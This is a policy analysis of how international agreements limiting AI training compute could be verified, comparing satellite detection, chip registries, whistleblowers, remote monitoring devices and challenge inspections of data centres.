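Cooling equipment is the most distinctive feature of a data centre seen from above. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks suspicious.

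Smaller clusters are much less conspicuous, as Koopmanschap and Barten show.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Shops and offices of all kinds |

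The best public test of satellite detection comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

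False alarms would be a problem too. If a classifier scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have 10,000 innocent sites to rule out.

Electricity records could help narrow the search for hidden data centres, because AI chips often run day and night while most businesses use less power after closing. But by one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 such mines, averaging about 75 MW each. Someone hiding a data centre could also generate their own electricity to stay out of the utility's records.

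Epoch AI used open sources (permits, company documents and satellite images) to identify sites holding about 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide. It was looking for the largest sites, so a broader search would find more. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power.

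These searches mostly involved owners who weren't trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because chips give off heat that is hard to mask, but note that a cheat could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Underwater equipment would leave a fainter trace on the surface if it were deeper and more spread out, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

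Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They stress that the effect of concealment is very uncertain because it has been little studied.

### What a hidden cluster could do

At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 290 days. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes.

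| H100s in the hidden cluster | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | 5,000 years |

Whether satellites are good enough depends on the rule being enforced. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, two would ban training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A cluster small enough to escape satellites would need at least about eight years to break that rule, by which time its chips would be badly out of date.

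The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a limit that 1,000 hidden chips could reach in a month. It would also make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. One hidden cluster of that size would take five years to break the training limit, but the registration threshold is this low because many small clusters could work together.

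No satellite will find two servers in an office. An agreement with such low limits needs other ways to find hidden chips.

### Following chips from the factory

The first alternative to searching for buildings is to track the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this partly because a secret cluster could occupy part of an existing data centre.

A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and does most of the specialised packaging that joins processors to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. ASML is the only company that builds the machines for printing the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, for now, a secret factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build.

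Verifiers could compare the records of different companies in the chip supply chain. Suppose memory makers report shipping 80 million gigabytes for a chip that uses 80 gigabytes, which is enough for a million chips. If the chip's designer reports selling 950,000, the verifier could ask what happened to the memory for the other 50,000. Some of it may be in a warehouse or on faulty chips. This check would reveal the companies' production and sales figures to the verifier, but no one would have to enter a data centre.

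A chip registry would continue tracking chips after they are sold. Owners would report each transfer, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Destruction needs checking because an owner could report working chips as scrapped and move them elsewhere.

The number of checks needed depends on how small a share of missing chips the verifier wants to detect. If 10,000 chips are missing from a registry of a million, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 10,000 are missing from a registry of 20 million, the same chance requires about 6,000 checks. The verifier could do many of these checks remotely by pinging chips, but it can't sample a chip that was never in the registry, whether by ping or by visit.

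Researchers have traced many chips to their owners, if not to their locations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unidentified owners in China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced.

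A million chips would be enough for 100 secret clusters of 10,000, but this is a rough upper limit on hidden capacity because most of the chips probably belong to ordinary businesses. To rule out even one cluster of that size by counting alone, the records would have to be accurate to about one chip in 2,000, or about one in a million for a cluster of 16.

Current records are nowhere near that accurate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip the country had obtained, noted that the question "remains unanswered". Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China is equivalent to about 3% of the world's AI computing power. This estimate depends heavily on an assumption that investigators had found about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. The assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

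Better accounting could make hidden chips easier to find. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. An investigator can start with that gap of about 50,000 chips, which is much easier than searching a continent for an unknown building. However, the gap doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted the chips or show where they are.

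Public documents reveal far less. Kondi searched Chinese government records covering July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 showed 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Kondi says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would run its own registry and could leave its secret projects out of it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the two governments would check each other's enforcement. Records from foreign suppliers would help with imported chips, but the verifier would need factory inspectors or some other source of information for chips made domestically.

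### Asking the people who know

Building and running a large cluster takes many people, some of whom have no particular loyalty to the project. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out electricians, builders and suppliers. Even a data centre built underwater to avoid satellites might need help from one of the few companies with experience of such work.

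Suppose that each of 287 people has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.99<sup>287</sup> ≈ 94%.

With a team of 20, the chance falls to 18%. A state could lower it further by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. AI may also help the state by doing work that used to require engineers, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

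A whistleblower programme is meant to make each person more willing to report. In the United States, people who report securities fraud can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million from a $415 million settlement, according to Wasil and colleagues. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people for reporting chip smuggling. It passed the Senate in May 2026 but still needed House approval, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

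For an international agreement, Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of their employer's declarations so that they can recognise a false one. Employees would also meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to cut off a potential informant. But a citizen of an authoritarian state might reasonably doubt that any foreign reward was worth the danger. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states.

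Verifiers could also interview employees who haven't come forward. A group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. An agreed list of questions would limit what employees revealed about their work. MIRI's draft treaty would extend interviews to cooling technicians and hardware vendors, and international verifiers would mainly spot-check what each government had found. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

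Finally, states can use their own spies and intercepted communications. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. MIRI's draft treaty suggests police could pose as chip buyers or sellers to infiltrate smuggling networks, then share what they learned with the international verifiers. Smaller countries in an agreement could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but they would have trouble judging an accusation if the accuser refused to show its evidence.

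The methods differ greatly in how much they intrude on the state under suspicion.

| Method | Does it need that state's consent? | What it could expose | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Not for foreign suppliers | Production and sales figures | Make chips at home and falsify the records |
| Chip registry | Yes | Who owns how much computing power | Leave out old, smuggled or secret chips |
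| Whistleblowers | No, but consent makes it easier to reach staff | Whatever an employee chooses to reveal | Use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Yes | Answers to agreed questions, and perhaps trade secrets | Coach the staff |
| Intelligence | No | Anything the spies can obtain | Counter-intelligence |

Intelligence gathering is the only method here designed to work against a state that refuses all cooperation. It is also the most intrusive, because spies can collect information unrelated to compliance. But rival states already spy on each other, so relying on intelligence to verify an agreement might add little to the intrusion they already face.

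### Why the search gets harder

Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes a month to train on 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but the cooling equipment for 1,000 would look normal on a hotel. Better chips would speed this up.

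An agreement that slowed AI research would give verifiers more time. Rahman assumes that efficiency might then improve by 50% a year, in which case each tenfold reduction in the compute needed would take nearly six years. But slower progress would also help patient cheats. At present, training a model for much longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman estimates that a run of about two years could be worthwhile under a strict treaty. In that time, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, compared with 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in four and a half months. However, the cheat would have to keep the secret for longer, which would give insiders more opportunities to report it.

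A cheat could avoid needing a large site by using distributed training, in which separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. Using a simulator based on published experiments, Rahman found that such networks could exceed the training limits in existing laws and proposed treaties even if every site stayed below the registration limit. The cost of training this way rises steeply for the largest models.

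The conclusion is well supported for small models but much less certain for frontier models. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than half the MIRI draft's limit and about 200 times less than 10<sup>26</sup>. The simulator is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman considers the overall finding robust but warns that the exact figures above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are very uncertain.

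MIRI responded by changing its draft treaty so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them could hold a large model without exceeding the limit on computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimated in April that the change would nearly double a cheat's costs and force it to use five times as many sites. Rahman's paper the following month put the extra cost at about 50% for a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Even nearly doubled costs might not deter a wealthy state.

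Rahman doesn't expect much from monitoring internet traffic, because the updates are encrypted and small enough to pass for ordinary household use. Limiting internet speeds would severely burden everyone else and still wouldn't stop a state. A registry and whistleblowers are more promising, because a distributed network needs extra chips to make up for wasted computing power, and technicians to install and maintain equipment at many sites. Financial investigators could look for the purchases, and evidence from one site might lead to the others.

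Rahman concludes that these methods together would make it possible to monitor distributed training again. But the simulator calculates only what a cheat could train and at what cost, not the chance of getting caught. The countermeasure ratings are Rahman's own judgments, and no one has tested the combination against a state.

Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could keep verification workable for longer by restricting chip production and perhaps large experiments with new algorithms. Production limits would fit well with factory records, but limits on experiments would be much more intrusive, because the verifier would need to know what researchers were working on as well as how many chips they had.

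## Could light-touch checks replace challenge inspections, or only make them rarer?

Remote checks could replace most challenge inspections of declared data centres, but very few inspections of undeclared buildings. Two invented cases show why. In both, a state suspects its rival of breaking an agreement that bans undeclared training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and requires owners to declare every large cluster.

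The accusing state could use either a challenge inspection on the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable or a light-touch system like Cankaya's low-trust design. In that design, taps hash network traffic, and both sides' computers repeat sampled work in a closed room. Power meters on the racks supplement these checks.

### A secret run in a declared data centre

In the first case, a declared site holds 100,000 H100s. An informant says that 30,000 of them spent about 97 days on an undeclared training run, long enough to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% of full speed.

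If the accusing state demanded a challenge inspection, inspectors could enter within 39 hours of the host learning which site they wanted to inspect. They would then have 84 hours to count chips, compare serial numbers and look for tampering. But a chip count can't reveal a past run, and the host would have had up to 39 hours to edit the logs and could withhold parts of them as trade secrets. Unless the host had made a mistake or an employee talked, the inspectors would probably leave without settling the accusation.

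The light-touch system would have been collecting evidence since before anyone was suspicious. The verifier already holds hashes of the traffic from those 97 days, so the host can't rewrite the records behind them. The check would go like this:

1. The verifier adds up the declared jobs. The site had about 233 million chip-hours available, and the secret run would have used 70 million of them. The host must either leave a gap of that size or fill it with false jobs.
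2. If there is a gap, the verifier compares it with the power readings, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.
3. If the declared jobs fill the time, the verifier picks records at random, in proportion to the chip time each one represents, and asks for the originals.
4. The computers in the closed room repeat that work and release a short verdict.

If 30% of the chip time were falsely declared, ten random challenges would have a 97% chance of selecting at least one false job. Repeating the ten pieces of work might take hours or a few days. Nobody new would enter the building, although guards and operators would already be there.

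This result holds only if the system was in place before the run began and the taps missed nothing. It is also easier to achieve at a site that only answers users' requests, because a secret run spread over many groups of chips would have to send its updates through the taps, where the declared requests couldn't explain them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, with the monitoring device on the data centre's link to the outside world. The device would record training data coming in and a finished model going out, but not the exchanges between chips inside the data centre.

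### A building on nobody's list

In the second case, satellite analysts notice cooling towers beside a small building that the rival has never declared, and suspect that the building holds 10,000 H100s.

Here the light-touch system collects almost no evidence, because the building has no taps and unregistered chips don't answer pings. Supplier records might show that some chips are missing, and a whistleblower might come forward, but gathering such evidence could take months. Unless an insider talked, the evidence probably wouldn't show whether the building contained AI chips or a cryptocurrency mine.

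The owner could offer a live video tour directed by an outside auditor. IAPS rates the effectiveness of such tours as medium, because the owner could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video.

A challenge inspection suits this case much better. The host could have up to 120 hours before it had to let inspectors in, but they would only need to establish whether the building holds AI chips, and how many. They could do that with every screen switched off and without reading any code. Managed access, which might hide the crucial evidence in the first case, would do little harm here.

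The host's best chance of hiding the chips would be to empty the building. At eight chips to a server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, a host has up to 24 hours between learning the location and having to start logging the vehicles that leave. Removing every server in that time would mean moving more than 50 an hour. A state that had rehearsed might manage it, but inspectors would still find an empty hall with a 10-megawatt cooling system, which the state would have to explain.

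If the inspectors found the chips, failing to declare them would itself be a breach, even if nobody could establish what they had computed. The verifier could then require monitors on the chips or insist that the host dismantle the cluster. If the inspectors found a cryptocurrency mine instead, the matter would be closed, though the accuser would be embarrassed.

The table compares the two procedures. The times for light-touch checks are rough estimates.

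| | Secret run: challenge inspection | Secret run: light-touch | Undeclared building: challenge inspection | Undeclared building: light-touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Accusing state makes a request, and international inspectors carry it out | Verifier picks records, and the host supplies them | Accusing state makes a request, and international inspectors carry it out | Analysts, chip suppliers and intelligence agencies |
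| Who enters | Inspectors, perhaps with an observer | Nobody new | Inspectors, perhaps with an observer | Nobody |
| What they see | Chips, and whatever logs the host shows | Verdicts on sampled records | Whether there are AI chips, and how many | Cooling equipment, power use, gaps in chip records |
| How long it takes | Up to 39 hours to get in, then 84 inside | Hours or days | Up to 120 hours to get in, then 84 inside | Weeks or months |
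| How it probably ends | Suspicion remains | Host cleared, or a mismatch to investigate | Chips found, or suspicion dropped | Stronger or weaker suspicion |

Better monitoring of declared sites could make the right to inspect more important. Anyone who expects to be caught cheating in a declared data centre has more reason to build a hidden one. States might request fewer inspections overall, but a larger share would concern undeclared buildings, and remote checks can't settle those cases.

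### What the proposals keep

Most published proposals keep the right to demand a visit. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of them. Six include challenge inspections, and seven have inspectors on site in some form. All four proposals that use verification features built into chips also keep challenge inspections. Only Anthony Aguirre's proposal has neither challenge inspections nor on-site inspectors. It relies on cryptographic proof of training and on controls in the hardware.

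Those four proposals have overlapping authors, however, so they are not independent opinions. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote three of them, and Miles Brundage co-wrote the fourth and one of Scher's three. The tally also doesn't show how much a proposal relies on each method it includes. Baker and colleagues, for example, include inspections for undeclared clusters only as a supplement, because somebody first has to identify a suspicious site. They rely more on whistleblowers and on tracking chips from the factory.

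Proposals also differ on whether to begin with human inspectors or technical checks. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, then reduce inspections as the chips' tamper-resistant features improved. IAPS's proposal for US chip exports would start with remote checks and send inspectors only to high-risk sites or after an anomaly. The difference makes sense because MIRI is planning for rival states that would have to start before the devices were ready, while IAPS is trying to make the most of a small enforcement agency.

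### Visits that check the monitors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose an international AI agency with three layers:

1. A global network would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services, and data that companies volunteer.
2. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or at a member's request. They would also make routine visits to the most important sites.
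3. Certain anomalies in computing would automatically set off a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

In such a hybrid, routine visits can have a narrower purpose than a challenge inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a version for a government and its own companies. Data centres would send auditors detailed but anonymous usage reports. Inspectors might later check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that their findings matched the reports, without needing to read the work itself.

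Cankaya's design for rival states makes a similar division. Inspectors would visit only to examine a random sample of the monitoring equipment, perhaps in a few racks. Like the quota visits under New START, these visits would not imply an accusation.

Baker and colleagues also propose a precaution used in nuclear inspections. The IAEA checks the design of a nuclear plant, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure the plant has no hidden rooms or pipes. Similar visits to a new data centre could rule out a secret hall behind the declared one.

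Routine visits can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to IAPS, the men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, and one posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. IAPS advises inspectors to check credentials in advance and to test whether the equipment works.

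A regulator could avoid entering the building by asking the owner, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips. IAPS rates this method "high" for effectiveness, the same as a visit, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

A new agency would also have to find inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap is less of a problem for routine visits, because checking a seal doesn't require an AI engineer. It matters more for investigating a disputed training run, which probably would require one.

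### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Governments have never used challenge inspections for chemical weapons, mainly because they don't want to make the accusation. Automatic triggers address that problem. They would also protect intelligence sources, because both sides would already have the record that triggered the inspection, and no government would need to reveal secret intelligence to justify it.

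The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 checks a day and that one check in 100,000 reports a mismatch when nothing is wrong. The expected number of false mismatches in a year is

10,000 × 365 / 100,000 ≈ 36.

If every alarm triggered an inspection, a single monitoring system would cause twice as many visits a year as New START allowed each side. Inspectors would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, or the host would refuse to let them in.

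Repeating the check removes some of these errors. If a computer in the closed room made a mistake, a second run should give the right answer. But if the original computation was faulty, the record is wrong, and every correct repeat will disagree with it.

Another solution is to act only on a cluster of mismatches. At the same error rate, a system would produce about three false mismatches in a 30-day month. If the threshold for acting were ten in a month, false mismatches would reach it by chance about once in 75 years. With 100 such systems around the world, there would still be slightly more than one false alarm a year, which an agency could handle.

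However, a higher trigger gives cheats more room. The effect depends on how many records break the rules.

| Share of records in violation | Average mismatches a month, including three false ones | Chance of reaching ten in a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33 | Almost 100% |

A cheat at the middle level would have about a 65% chance of setting off the alarm within a year. In Cankaya's example of a fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, this cheat would make 170,000 forbidden requests every day.

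Either side might also manipulate the trigger. A host could let its equipment become unreliable, so that real violations were hard to distinguish from faults. A verifier that wanted to inspect the building could try to make its own device report mismatches. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on an acceptable rate of faults. This would discourage both, but negotiators would need data from long trials to set the rate.

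Triggers would be less useful for undeclared buildings, because they would have to rely on indirect evidence such as electricity use. If analysts watched 1,000 large buildings with steady power demand and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, they would produce 120 false alarms a year. People would have to review these before sending inspectors, which could make the decision political again. The host could still refuse entry.

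### Finding out what a mismatch means

A mismatch might come from a secret job, a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling which the attribution problem.

Since the verifier can neither excuse every mismatch nor punish every one, the two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate. Cankaya says that the procedure should reveal more at each stage until it establishes whether the cause was an error or malice, but leaves the details open because they are partly political. Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity:

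1. **Ask for an explanation.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could deal with most problems quietly.
2. **Investigate one area more closely.** The verifier could sample more records, chips or employees at the site in question.
3. **Reveal more.** The tests could release more than a yes or no. More people could see the declarations, starting with the host's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier reading the code.
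4. **Pause.** In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the host switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. **Apply a partial penalty.** This would deter a state from combining many small, ambiguous violations into a large one.

Suppose that each of the first three steps explains 80% of the cases that reach it. Of 36 false mismatches a year, about seven would need a closer investigation, and one or two would require the host to reveal more. Only about one every three years would remain unexplained. The 80% figure is invented, but even moderately successful early steps would make serious disputes rare. A challenge inspection would fit naturally after the third step, when there was no more remote evidence to examine.

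An investigation also needs the original records, and customers may not want a company to keep them. Baker and colleagues suggest that records could be kept for as little as a few days when there are no discrepancies. That might be too short if a suspicion arises weeks later, as in the case of the informant. A better option is for the verifier to choose a random sample of hashes, without seeing what they represent, and for the host to keep only the matching records. Storing usage data is affordable, since it would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

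### How soon could this work?

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), are the most optimistic about rules for computations in data centres. They judge that such rules are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years.

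Their forecast rests on some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which make its conclusion more convincing. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms rapidly reduce the computing power needed, and that an agreement has to cover secret military work. But the forecast also requires political will, and the rivals would have to build and guard a neutral data centre together. Most of the checking there would be automated, perhaps with human judgment for rare ambiguous cases.

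In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their report says that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately. These findings concern technical feasibility and assume that governments would accept foreign inspectors in their data centres, which light-touch methods are meant to avoid.

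Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect cheaters to get around the devices until research advances, and they call for pilot projects and for experts to attack the designs. They set a demanding standard because they have in mind a state determined to hide a violation. A regulator checking domestic companies could start with weaker tools.

All three groups agree that verification needs much more research and think that states could eventually do it. They differ mainly on how quickly engineers could make the devices secure and how much access governments would allow in the meantime.

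Combining the methods may be harder than using any one of them. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, though too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. But Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware checks, destructive tests of samples and continuous monitoring. Its designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

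### Costs and early trials

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. Cankaya also wants the equipment to be deployable within weeks or months, but Baker and colleagues give a reason to doubt that schedule. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

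Inspectors' salaries would be a minor expense by comparison. A team of 30 would cost $3.9 million a year at the top of the IAEA and OPCW pay range, or $15 million at the lowest salary quoted for senior AI engineers.

Trials in 2026 have covered only parts of a system. In one, samdorey's *Memory Wipes* tested a way to show that a computer's memory contains no secret model. The verifier sends a short starting number, which the computer must use to generate enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then requests values from random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A computer that had kept a secret model in that space could not answer some of the requests in time.

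Tests on Nvidia H200 chips suggest the method would take about 43 minutes on one tray of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, or about 24 hours if the disks were included. A monthly wipe would take up about 0.1% of the tray's working time without the disks and about 3% with them. The machines would have to run the wipe at the same time, or a cheat could move the model from one to another. A wipe could stop a secret run in progress and destroy the model, provided the taps showed that nobody had copied it elsewhere, but it can't show that a secret run never took place.

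Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting by adding equipment to a data centre that only runs finished models. It is still unclear whether manufacturers could make enough taps that are both secure and fast.

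Export controls could provide a tougher test before any treaty exists, because smugglers, unlike volunteers in a pilot project, would have a real incentive to defeat the checks. IAPS looked for methods that the US government and companies could introduce within about a year, and suggests that experience with them could help in monitoring later international agreements. Smugglers would still be weaker opponents than a state that could build its own chips and practise attacks in secret.
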